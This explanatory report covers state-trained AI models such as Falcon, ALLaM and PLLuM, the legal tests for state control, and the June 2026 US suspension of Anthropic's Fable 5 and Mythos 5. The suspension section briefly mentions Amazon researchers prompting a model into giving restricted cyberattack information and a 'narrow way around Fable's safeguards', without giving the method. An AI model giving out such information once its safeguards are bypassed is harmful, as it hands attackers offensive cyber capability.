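# State-trained foundation models and the reach of AI law

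## What state-trained models are and why it matters whether rules reach them

State-trained models are large AI models developed by governments or by bodies and companies they control. Falcon from the United Arab Emirates, ALLaM from Saudi Arabia, PLLuM from Poland and Apertus from Switzerland are among the best known. Britain instead gives developers it chooses time on a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI. Legislators wrote most existing rules on AI development with private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in mind, and it is unclear how far those rules apply when the developer is a state.

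### Models, weights and computing

A foundation model, such as the ones behind chatbots, is a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. It consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine its output for any input. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights and repeatedly has the model predict the next word in a text, compares the prediction with the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of words, the predictions are good enough to be useful. The developer then usually adds a shorter round of training on examples and graded tasks so that the model follows instructions.

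Anyone with a model's weights (its trained parameters) and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open weights, which anyone may download under licence terms that may or may not be open source. The choice greatly affects control, because a company can shut down a model on its own servers within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

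Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. (FLOPS, or FLOP/s, measures a machine's speed.) For example, 1,000 AI chips that each sustain 10^15 operations a second, a round number for recent hardware, would together reach 10^23 FLOP in about 28 hours and 10^25 in about 116 days. Reaching 10^26 would take them a little over three years, or about four months with ten times as many chips. A university with a good machine can manage 10^23 FLOP, but 10^26 requires a very big data centre.

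### Thresholds and caps

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. Regulators like the measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, though the link is loose. Three numbers come up again and again:

- 10^23 FLOP: the European Commission treats a model above this line that can generate language, images or video as a general-purpose AI model, whose provider must inform companies building on it and have a copyright policy.
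- 10^25 FLOP: EU law presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission's AI Office and assess and mitigate that risk.
- 10^26 FLOP: California law counts whoever trains the model as a frontier developer, who must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents.

The lowest figure comes from guidelines, not from the text of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines are not legally binding, but they set out how the Commission will interpret the Act when enforcing it. They also exempt some providers of open-source models from some of their duties, which matters here because several state developers publish their models' weights.

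A compute cap is a proposed limit on training compute that no developer may exceed, whereas a developer may cross a compute threshold but takes on extra duties by doing so. For a government training its own models, a threshold would require some documentation and testing, while a cap would rule out a capability that the government may regard as a matter of national security.

### Five ways a state can be involved

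People use "government AI" for arrangements that have little in common legally. A state can train the model itself, with public employees doing the work at a research institute or university, as Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute did with Falcon. It can own the developer, a company with its own staff and accounts. It can commission the model, as Poland's digital ministry did with PLLuM, which a consortium of research institutions built. It can fund a firm through grants or investment and leave the model to the firm. Britain does this with a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, whose early recipients include the start-ups Cursive and Ineffable Intelligence (Hazell 2026, *UK Sovereign AI*). Or it can supply the computer. Hazell, who works at the centre that runs Isambard-AI, describes how the company Prima Mente uses its allocation on that machine to build biological foundation models for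 research on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

Real projects mix these. South Korea sponsors a competition among companies to build the best domestic model, so the state both picks the contestants and backs them. One Saudi product combines state money and a Saudi name with Chinese training. *'Sovereign AI' is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, presented an Arabic-language model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax.

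These differences matter legally because duties have to be assigned to someone. In the EU they fall on the provider, the person or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A government that trains or commissions a model and releases it under its own name looks like a candidate for that role. If a government has only lent a supercomputer, the candidate is the firm that used it. The term state developer accordingly covers a government body, or an entity that a government owns or controls, that trains a foundation model or has one trained and releases it under its own name. A state that only provides funding or hardware is not the developer, though it can still have a great deal of influence over what gets built.

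### Why governments want their own models

A sovereign AI programme is a government plan to secure AI models or computing under national control, regardless of who trains the models. Governments' reasons for wanting that control vary by region. In Gordon's rough account, European governments worry about personal data, those in the Middle East and much of Asia hope for a domestic industry, and those of smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier will cut them off.

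Language is the easiest motive to defend. English and Mandarin have enormous bodies of digital text to train on, but most other languages do not, including some with many speakers. Gordon puts Cantonese and Korean at around 80 million speakers each and Indonesian at more than 200 million. Pak-Sun Ting, founder of Votee AI, a private Hong Kong company with a Cantonese model, told Gordon that schools, health care and police communications there all operate in Cantonese, and that AI that can't handle it is close to useless for them. The case for language is therefore largely about public services. Training a model for this purpose is also fairly cheap. Ting said Votee trained its model for around $250,000, and argued that governments, the most likely customers, don't need the most powerful systems. If he is right, many state models will be small, and some may never come near the higher thresholds.

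Prestige is harder to document, since few ministers give it as their reason. The World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) comes close to documenting it, observing that governments increasingly believe the ability to develop AI helps determine a country's standing and influence. The Forum counts over 60 countries with a published national AI strategy, but only "a handful" that have put dedicated money into sovereign computing.

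There is also the fear of losing access, which reflects a real dependence on other countries. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, cites official EU figures showing that the bloc relies on outside countries for more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing. Nolan also cites an estimate by the research firm Epoch AI that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure.

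The case for training a model because of this fear is less clear than politicians tend to assume. Powerful open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are free to download, and a government with its own data centre can run one without permission. Fear of a cut-off is therefore a better argument for owning machines and holding copies of weights than for training from scratch. The World Economic Forum similarly argues that most countries do better by choosing which layers to build at home and relying on trusted partners for the rest. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should develop smaller, more efficient models, and doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points in capability would justify an all-out race. These objections are sensible, but politicians had to weigh them against a cut-off that had actually happened.

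### The withdrawal of June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has safeguards meant for general use. Anthropic lifted some of these for Mythos, which it gave only to selected users.

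The trouble seems to have started with Amazon, a competitor and business partner. Fortune (2026) recounts press reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, went to senior officials the day before, after Amazon researchers used a series of prompts to get restricted information about cyberattacks out of the model. It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to run those tests.

The order was an export-control directive that covered foreigners both in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. Because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained, Anthropic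 switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said the government had shown it only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, which turned up minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It added that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, and the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell who was right about the danger. The procedure is easier to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had gone through no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

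The government began easing the ban on 26 June, when it let Anthropic give Mythos to a group of US companies and federal agencies, more than 100 of them according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). It lifted the controls, with conditions, on 30 June, and access returned worldwide on 1 July. The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick also reserved the right to bring back a licence requirement. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile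 and damaging to global safety and governance.

Other governments cared less about the reasons for the Anthropic ban than about the risk it revealed in relying on big AI models. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reported that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "over-reliance on certain models" and urged countries to build and diversify.

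Britain reportedly first sought an exemption from the ban. Koopman (2026), in *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, describes days of lobbying by Downing Street and repeats a Telegraph report in which one unnamed source gave the country "zero chance" of special treatment. A single anonymous source is thin evidence of what Washington told London, but the account fits what followed. The US government restored Mythos to American organisations, then lifted the controls for all countries together, with no separate step for allies. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security and defence. Ministers had announced a £1.1 billion hardware plan, including a £750 million supercomputer due in 2030, earlier in the week of the shutdown, so the spending was not a response to it. Hazell, whose own centre stands to gain from such spending,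 cited the ban as an argument for sovereign AI, calling it the entire case in one event.

India sought both alternatives and guarantees. Within days, the government asked its policy think tank, Niti Aayog, to find the gaps in the national AI strategy, according to an Economic Times report that Kumar summarises in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. A national programme launched in 2024 already had an allocation of 10,372 crore rupees (about 104 billion rupees) and more than 38,000 graphics processors. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*, noted public proposals for a larger fund of $5 billion a year and calls to rely on open-source models. Indian officials also raised the "kill switch" with the Americans at a summit in Washington. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry,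 said afterwards that the United States had assured India that access, once provided, would not end. This is the Indian account of the conversation, reported in Seth (2026), *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*. Five days later, Lutnick wrote that the controls could return.

South Korea went furthest towards a new model. On 16 July its science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced that the country would have its own cybersecurity model by the end of the year, made by training its existing sovereign models further on security data. Park (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that analysts doubt Seoul's longer-term aim of matching the world's best systems, because it is short of computing capacity and experience with large-scale training. Anthropic's models had alarmed Washington because they were skilled at finding and exploiting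 software flaws, and the ban gave another government a reason to build that skill into its own model.

### A rule written for companies

The June order worked because there was a company to send it to. Anthropic had to obey, but it could also argue in public and had a commercial reason to get the matter settled. When a ministry trains a model, the government that would issue such an order is also the developer.

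A private developer can also refuse its government. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which stopped military contractors from using its AI in their work for the armed forces. A state that trains its own model has no supplier that might refuse, which is part of the appeal for the state and a reason for outsiders to want some other check.

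The hazards of a model come from what it can do and who can get access to it, and 10^25 operations of training can produce the same model on a public machine as on a private one. But if a rule covers only companies, a government can train that model without being covered by it. Do the rules now in force leave this gap, and have states trained any models large enough for it to matter?

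## Models made by government bodies and state-owned companies

It is often unclear whether a model's developer is the state, and this has to be settled before asking whether a rule reaches it as a state developer. The UAE's Falcon models come from a limited company that works as the research arm of a government council. A Saudi state authority built ALLaM, then passed it to a company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Poland's digital ministry publishes PLLuM under its own name, but universities and research institutes trained it, starting from models that foreign companies had built.

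### Five tests of belonging to the state

Legal form is the easiest test to apply. A ministry is part of the government. An authority or agency usually exists because a law or decree created it to carry out public functions. A company is a separate legal person that owns property, signs contracts and can normally go bankrupt without bankrupting its owner. Governments set up companies partly to get this separation, and courts are often reluctant to disregard it.

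Ownership means holding shares in the developer or, for a particular model, the rights to it. Control means being able to direct the developer's decisions. TII (2023), the Abu Dhabi institute behind Falcon, included a usable definition of control in the licence for its first models. Under that definition, one entity controls another if it has the power to direct its management, by contract or otherwise, owns at least half of its shares, or is its beneficial owner (the party that enjoys the benefits of ownership, even if the shares are registered to someone else). Control can therefore exist without ownership, for instance where a government appoints a foundation's board.

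The budget test is based on who pays for the staff and computing. It is weak evidence by itself, because governments also pay many private suppliers. The name on the release shows little about who did the work, but it matters legally because it helps determine who counts as the provider under EU law.

Whether a developer counts as a state developer depends on who owns or controls it and whose name is on the release. Legal form and budget are supporting evidence. None of the five tests establishes who did the training, which differs in each country.

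### Falcon and the council behind it

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is state-controlled. TII (2026) describes itself as the applied research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council. It has ten research centres, in fields ranging from AI and cryptography to propulsion and directed energy. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) reports that the council's secretary-general, Faisal al Bannai, also advises the UAE's president and presented the model as a sign of the country's commitment to open AI.

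In legal form, however, TII is a company. The 2023 licence gives its full name as "Technology Innovation Institute – Sole Proprietorship L.L.C.", a limited liability company with a single owner. The licence does not name the owner, but the council is the most likely one. If it does own TII, then TII meets its own licence's definition of a controlled entity through both management and ownership. TII may also have income besides public money, since the licence provided for royalties from commercial users. The models carry the institute's name rather than the government's. Falcon's maker can therefore be accurately described as either a company or an arm of the Abu Dhabi government.

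TII's researchers built Falcon themselves, but they did not do all of the training on their own machines. When Amazon (2025) announced that it would offer more Falcon models to its cloud customers, it described them as "trained on AWS infrastructure", meaning the data centres of its cloud business, Amazon Web Services. It did not specify which generations it meant. A state can evidently train its own model and still depend on an American company for computing power.

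### Why Falcon shrank

The models covered by the 2023 licence had between 1 and 40 billion parameters. Falcon-180B, released later that year, had more than four times as many as the largest of them. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) singles out this figure as exceptional for an open model. No later Falcon model has come near Falcon-180B's size. The largest Falcon 3 model, from the end of 2024, had 10 billion parameters, and the models that TII released in the first half of 2026 range from 600 million to 34 billion.

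Part of the explanation is the hardware needed to run a large model. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so Falcon-180B's weights take up about 360 gigabytes. The best AI chips of 2023 typically had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user needed at least five of them just to load the model. A 34-billion-parameter model takes up 68 gigabytes and fits on one such chip. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, and a 600-million-parameter model takes up little more than one gigabyte, which a phone can hold. Few ministries or hospitals own a rack of data-centre chips, so a state that wants them to use its model has a good reason to make a small one.

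Developers also learned to get more out of each parameter. Falcon-180B saw about 19 tokens of text for every parameter. That is close to the ratio of 20 to 1 that DeepMind researchers had found in 2022 to make the best use of a fixed training budget. But their calculation left out the cost of using the model afterwards. If millions of people will use it, it pays to train a smaller model on far more text than the ratio suggests, and most developers have since moved in that direction. (For the same reason, fewer parameters need not mean less training compute.)

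The largest technical change came with Falcon-H1, a hybrid of two designs. Most language models are Transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention that compares each token with every earlier one. A text of n tokens therefore requires about n²/2 comparisons, and a text eight times as long requires 64 times as many. Attention is precise because the model has direct access to every earlier word, but it takes a great deal of computation for long documents.

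The other half of the hybrid, a state space model called Mamba, keeps a running memory of fixed size instead. In simplified form, it updates the memory at each token by the rule

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)

where x(t) is the current token, h(t) is the memory after reading it, and A and B determine how much of the old memory survives and how much of the new token goes in. Mamba adjusts these values to the token in front of it, so that it can hold on to a name and let a filler word fade. Each token costs the same amount of work however long the text is, so doubling the length only doubles the cost. The drawback is that a fixed memory has to discard things, and the exact wording of a clause 100 pages back may be among them.

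*Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (Boussaha, Alyafeai and colleagues, 2026) describes TII's Arabic models with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. They use the Falcon-H1 design, in which every layer runs attention and Mamba side by side and combines their outputs. The two larger models accept up to 256,000 tokens at once, or about 200,000 words, whereas TII's previous Arabic model was limited to 32,000 tokens. TII trained them on around 300 billion tokens, split almost equally between Arabic, English and a multilingual mix, and added dialects because earlier Arabic text collections leaned towards the formal written language.

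The 34-billion-parameter model scored about 75% on a public leaderboard of Arabic tests, ahead of Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. Boussaha and colleagues credit the hybrid design, better data and the later rounds of training, but the score doesn't show how much each contributed. The comparison also somewhat favours TII, because its model specialises in Arabic and Llama is a general model. It still shows that a state laboratory can beat a much larger foreign model at the job the state cares about, which is enough for most public services.

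Falcon H1R, also from January 2026, uses the hybrid design for reasoning. TII further trained a 7-billion-parameter H1 model to solve problems in mathematics and code. According to TII figures reported by Aletihad, Falcon H1R scored 88.1% on a set of 2024 competition mathematics problems, against 86.2% for a 15-billion-parameter model from ServiceNow. It also produced text nearly twice as fast as a similar-sized model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Speed matters more for reasoning models because they write out long intermediate steps before answering.

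Falcon Perception, from May 2026, has only 600 million parameters and is designed to interpret images. A user can ask it to find the red car in a photograph or to read a scanned document. Many such systems use one model to process the image and another to interpret it, whereas Perception handles image and text together from its first layer. TII reports that Perception matches Meta's SAM 3, a leading model for outlining objects in pictures, on one standard test. TII says it kept the model small because factories and robots face limits on computing, delay, security and cost.

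These are sound engineering reasons, but they are also convenient for an institute that cannot outspend OpenAI or Google. Such an institute does well to compete on efficiency, and it would probably praise small models in its announcements whether or not it had chosen them freely.

### ALLaM's move from an authority to a company

Saudi Arabia's first ALLaM models were built by the National Center for Artificial Intelligence, part of the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government body that also regulates AI. HUMAIN's *ALLaM-7B-Instruct-preview*, the technical notes for the 7-billion-parameter version, states that SDAIA also funded the release and that nothing the model writes counts as a statement by SDAIA.

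SDAIA adapted some ALLaM models from existing open ones and trained others, including this one, from scratch. Because Arabic text is scarce, SDAIA trained the model first on 4 trillion tokens of English, to give it general knowledge and patterns of reasoning, and then on 1.2 trillion tokens of mixed Arabic and English. The mixture includes English to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Training on Arabic alone would have kept adjusting the weights to suit Arabic and could have erased what the model had learned in English. In total, the model was trained on about 740 tokens per parameter, nearly 40 times Falcon-180B's ratio.

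ALLaM's performance in Arabic depends on the test. In its developers' own comparison, it averages 64.4 on a set of Arabic tests, against 60.6 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The lead comes largely from Saudi material. On multiple-choice questions from the Saudi school curriculum, ALLaM scores 91.8, the same-size Qwen model 66.4, and a Qwen model with ten times as many parameters 86.9. Either ALLaM learned the Saudi curriculum very well or its training text included material very similar to the questions. The gap with the same-size Qwen model is much smaller on Arabic tests from outside Saudi Arabia. ALLaM leads by about six points on one from a university in Abu Dhabi and trails by a fraction of a point on OpenAI's translated test.

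In English, the model averages 46.9, behind the small Qwen at 54.7 and a Falcon 3 model of the same size at 58.0. The method may well have preserved the English ability the model gained from its first 4 trillion tokens, but that ability was weaker than its competitors'. Weaker English may be an acceptable tradeoff for a public service in Riyadh.

In May 2025 Saudi Arabia launched HUMAIN, a company under its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* describes a merger that combined the Saudi Company for AI, SDAIA's model development team, and specialists from Aramco Digital and Tonomus. HUMAIN also took over developing and selling ALLaM.

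This changed the developer's legal form and perhaps its budget, but hardly affected who controlled it. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, chairs HUMAIN (刘, 2026, *沙特基于MiniMax M3推出阿拉伯语大模型*). A company whose chairman runs the government is not obviously further from the state than an agency several levels below him. But because HUMAIN is a company, a statute that exempts public authorities might not exempt it.

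### What outsiders found about the 34-billion model

HUMAIN's first large release, in August 2025, was ALLaM 34B, a model with 34 billion parameters, and a free chat application built around it. Middle East AI News reported that the model was new and trained from scratch, not an updated version of SDAIA's. But *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, a paper that tested the model through the chat application, presents it as one of SDAIA's models, which HUMAIN "subsequently adopted". Both accounts could be roughly true. HUMAIN was about three months old, which is a short time to prepare the data for a model of this size, train it and test it, so the team may have begun the work at SDAIA and finished it at HUMAIN. If so, it is hard to say whether an authority or a company trained the model, and examining the model would not settle the question.

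In Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN to Launch ‘Allam,’ the First Arabic AI Foundation Model*, HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, credited 40 researchers with doctorates, all based in the kingdom, and private datasets that HUMAIN will never put on the internet. The newspaper called ALLaM the first foundation model developed from scratch in Saudi Arabia, which seems inconsistent with SDAIA's earlier 7-billion-parameter model. It also reported that filters on the user's questions and the model's answers keep conversations within the region's cultural, social and political norms. Amin denied that this was censorship. Either way, a company under the crown prince decides what the model may discuss, which is one of the more practical consequences of state control.

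There has been little outside testing. For *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*, the chat application answered 23 prompts five times each. Three AI models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) then graded the 115 answers out of five. The averages were high:

| What the prompts tested | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Creative writing | 4.92 |
| Switching between languages | 4.92 |
| Modern Standard Arabic | 4.74 |
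| Reasoning | 4.64 |
| Safety | 4.54 |
| Dialects | 4.21 |

Dialects scored lowest, although Amin had promoted them as a strength. The scores deserve only modest weight. There were only about two prompts each for standard Arabic, five dialects and several other skills. Each prompt was asked five times, which measures consistency more than ability. The judges were language models, which may miss things an Egyptian or a Jordanian would notice at once. The safety score is for the whole application, including its filters, so it might not hold for the model alone.

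The other outside measurement comes from a rival, TII, and covers only the smaller model, ALLaM-7B. For its January 2026 comparison, TII tested the newest ALLaM-7B release and got a better result than the public leaderboard showed, but still ranked it below its own 7-billion-parameter Falcon model, which scored 71.7%. The ALLaM developers' table puts ALLaM more than 20 points ahead of Falcon, but that was an older Falcon without the Arabic specialisation. Because the two neighbouring governments have each published a table that puts their own model first, buyers would do well to run their own tests.

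### The model HUMAIN bought from MiniMax

In September 2026, HUMAIN presented humain-m3, an Arabic model with 428 billion parameters, which makes it much larger than any ALLaM. The state is a customer in this case. The headline of HUMAIN's announcement (2026) includes "Developed by MiniMax", and the text, which GDN Online carried, describes the model as "commissioned by HUMAIN and delivered by MiniMax", a Chinese company listed in Hong Kong.

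MiniMax started from its M3 line, whose main model it had released openly in June, and continued training on more than a trillion tokens of text originally written in Arabic. Models in this line use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a routing step sends each token to just a few of many specialised sub-networks. Only a fraction of the 428 billion parameters act on any given token, so the model needs less computation to run than its size suggests, though its owner still has to store all of it.

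According to Dou's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3*, HUMAIN reported that its model averaged 89.37% on seven public Arabic tests, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. HUMAIN chose the tests and published the scores itself, so this is a seller's claim for now. Researchers and developers received the model before MiniMax or HUMAIN had completed its safety training. HUMAIN planned to release the weights after that training, with a target of October 2026.

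MiniMax, a private Chinese company, trained humain-m3 for HUMAIN, which the Saudi state owns. HUMAIN still counts as a state developer because it is state-owned, ordered the model and released it under its own name. However, HUMAIN planned to publish the weights under MiniMax's licence, so MiniMax would set the terms on which others may use the model.

A year earlier, Amin had presented ALLaM as proof that the Arab world could train AI "according to our own standards". HUMAIN says it is still developing the ALLaM family, so humain-m3 does not necessarily mean that it has given up training its own models. But it bought its near-frontier model, which was probably the quickest way to get one. The purchase reduced Saudi Arabia's dependence on American developers but made it dependent on a Chinese one.

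### PLLuM and the foreign models beneath it

The Polish case is the simplest to classify, because PLLuM belongs to the state on all five tests. The digital ministry is part of the government, and an account named Ministry of Digital Affairs of Poland publishes PLLuM on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. OPI PIB's *PLLuM*, from one of the institutes that did the work, states that the ministry supervises the project and owns all its results. The ministry had spent 14.5 million zloty by February 2025 and announced another 19 million, roughly $8 million in total. In Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji's *Wzór publicznego streszczenia treści treningowych dla modeli AI ogólnego przeznaczenia* (2026), a form that EU law requires, the ministry names itself as the provider of three PLLuM models and gives 21 May 2026 as the date they went on the EU market.

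Six institutions led by Wrocław University of Science and Technology, rather than the ministry's own staff, built the first generation of the Polish model. For the second, the ministry funded a larger consortium called HIVE AI. NASK's *Development and pilot implementation of large language models in Polish public administration* describes a group of eight, led by NASK, that worked from February to the end of 2025. NASK is a state-owned research institute, according to Polskie Radio, and another member, the Center for Information Technology, is a state-run body that builds government software. Much of the first generation's training ran on two academic supercomputers in Wrocław and Kraków. If public universities and institutes count as part of the state, then the state did the Polish share of the training.

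That share is fairly small. The researchers did try to train a model from scratch, as Kocoń and colleagues describe. They took the design of a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, started with random weights and trained it on their full collection of mainly Polish text. They also gave it a new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Mistral's original tokenizer, designed mostly around English, splits the average Polish word into 3.14 tokens. The new one splits it into 2.19, which makes the model about 30% more efficient on Polish text, although English takes more computation to process.

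The resulting model wrote grammatical Polish but often made things up, and other models of its size clearly outperformed it. Kocoń and colleagues attribute this to a lack of text. Leading models learn from trillions of tokens, while the Polish collection had about 140 billion after cleaning (or 180 billion by another count in the same paper). Copyright made the shortage worse, since only about 30 billion tokens had licences open enough for a model that businesses could use.

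The team tested whether repeating the same text in training could make up for this shortage. They trained another model on its text four times and compared the versions after each pass. The version after one pass did best and the version after four did worst, a sign that the model had begun to memorise the text. The results suggest that a lack of text was as much an obstacle to a fully Polish model as a lack of computing power, and that a larger grant would not have quickly fixed the shortage of text.

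As a compromise, the PLLuM team also added Polish tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 model and continued training it. Polish words then took up fewer tokens, but the model performed worse than Llama did when trained further with its original vocabulary. The published PLLuM models therefore start from foreign weights that already contain most of the models' knowledge, and further training shifts them towards Polish. In the later stages, the most helpful step was a final pass on about 500 million tokens of carefully chosen text, with a gradually falling learning rate so that training changed the weights less and less. This pass made the models' answers noticeably more coherent.

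The second generation follows the same plan. *Launch of the New PLLuM Language Models*, from the Institute of Slavic Studies PAS, announced 11 models with 4 to 70 billion parameters that can draft more than 20 types of official document. According to Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, the smallest of the three models on its form is based on Google's Gemma 3, the 8-billion-parameter model on Llama 3.1 and the 12-billion-parameter model on Mistral Nemo. NASK's director, Radosław Nielek, told Forsal.pl in *PLLuM zyska wzrok jeszcze w tym roku* (2026) that a version that can also interpret images in the context of Polish culture was nearly finished in September 2026.

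Adapting a foreign model makes good sense for the Polish ministry, which wanted an assistant for its citizens' app and a tool for clerks, and got both for very little money by the standards of the field. But it complicates the claim to own all the results. PLLuM's first 8- and 70-billion-parameter models came out under Meta's Llama licence, so Meta's conditions still apply to them even though the ministry publishes them.

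Building on a private company's model also makes responsibility harder to assign. Google, Meta or Mistral did most of the training behind a PLLuM model before any Polish institution worked on it. If a rule assigns duties to whoever is named on the release, the ministry in Warsaw is responsible, but if it assigns them to whoever did most of the training, a private company abroad is.

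## Models trained on public supercomputers or by firms the state selects

Britain, South Korea and India select universities and companies to train large models. The state often pays for much of the computing but may not be named on the model. In Switzerland, by contrast, public institutions own the supercomputer, employ the researchers and are named on the model.

### The machine in Bristol

Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer, contains 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips". Each combines an ordinary processor with a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI training. Hewlett Packard Enterprise supplied the chips and the University of Bristol operates them, according to *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a notice from UKRI, the government's research funding agency. The government put £225 million into the machine, which the university switched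 on in July 2025. A year later it had around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the university's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*.

The Treasury provided the money through UKRI, as a grant to the university that runs from October 2023 to December 2029. The university bought and installed the machine with it, so Isambard-AI appears to be the university's property, although the state pays for it and decides who may use it. The grant had a safety purpose from the start. The University of Bristol's *Schedule 4*, an annex to the contract that users accept, gives the aim as supporting research that "informs frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety", along with research by universities, non-profit organisations and public bodies.

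Another annex, the University of Bristol's *Schedule 1*, reproduces parts of the grant agreement. It defines the state-funded project as buying and running the machine and managing access to it, and expressly excludes users' research. Under the agreement, whoever generates intellectual property on the machine normally owns it. A government lawyer could cite those two clauses to argue that Britain is not responsible for a model trained in Bristol.

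### Who gets time, and on what terms

Users receive time in GPU hours (one GPU running for one hour), and the whole machine can supply about 130,000 a day. Newcomers can get up to 10,000, or less than two hours on the full machine, and small and medium-sized companies up to 20,000. The University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack* puts the largest awards, for national science projects, at up to a million GPU hours, or a little over a week on the full machine.

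For the smallest awards, officials from UKRI and the business and science department carry out what UKRI calls a light-touch review, asking whether the use of AI is novel, who will benefit from the results, and whether the project supports government priorities. They sort the applications into three tiers and use partial randomisation to choose among similar ones when there is not enough computing time for all. Expert panels have reviewed applications for larger awards. The call for the first big projects, *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), invited university and public-sector researchers to propose work in fields that included defence and national security. The panel judged proposals on their fit with those fields, their ambition, and the applicants' experience with large-scale computing. The criteria did not include safety, though a later call for science projects included responsible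 research among its criteria.

Companies also have to satisfy subsidy law. Under the newcomers' scheme, free computing may cover at most 45% of a project's eligible costs for a small company developing a product, and at most 25% for a large one. The company has to fund the rest, so the state contributes less than half of the eligible costs.

Anyone who logs in to the supercomputer accepts the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*. Users must comply with the EU AI Act "where relevant" and with any British laws on AI, follow government guidance on AI, obey export controls and keep highly classified work off the machine. The university takes no responsibility for their compliance and limits its own liability to £1,000 in most cases. It may halt a running program to protect the machine or the university's legitimate interests, and it may end access if someone's use poses a security risk to others.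 The terms do not require users to test a model for dangerous abilities or disclose how much computing went into it.

The clause about the EU AI Act adds a contractual sanction. If a developer falls under the Act and breaks it, the university can end that developer's access without waiting for a regulator. The words "where relevant" mean that the clause does not extend the Act to developers whom the Act would not otherwise cover.

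The terms on business use are harder to understand. Users must not put the machine to "any commercial use", and they must share useful results with the public. These terms suit academics, but the government also sends start-ups to Bristol to build products. Its guidance, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes one scheme as support for developing AI products before they reach the market. Perhaps officials treat training as research and count only the later sales as commercial. Or the start-ups may have negotiated separate terms, since Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by Sovereign AI* describes a separate application route for them. A start-up under the ordinary terms would have to make its results freely available.

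### A Welsh model on Nvidia's foundations

The best-known language project on the machine is UK-LLM, which researchers at University College London (UCL) started in 2023 under the name BritLLM. They built its Welsh model with Bangor University and Nvidia. Wales has about 850,000 Welsh speakers, and there is far less Welsh text to train on than English. Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles* describes how the team therefore started with two models that Nvidia had already released, Llama Nemotron Super (49 billion parameters) and Nemotron Nano (9 billion). The team trained both further on Welsh.

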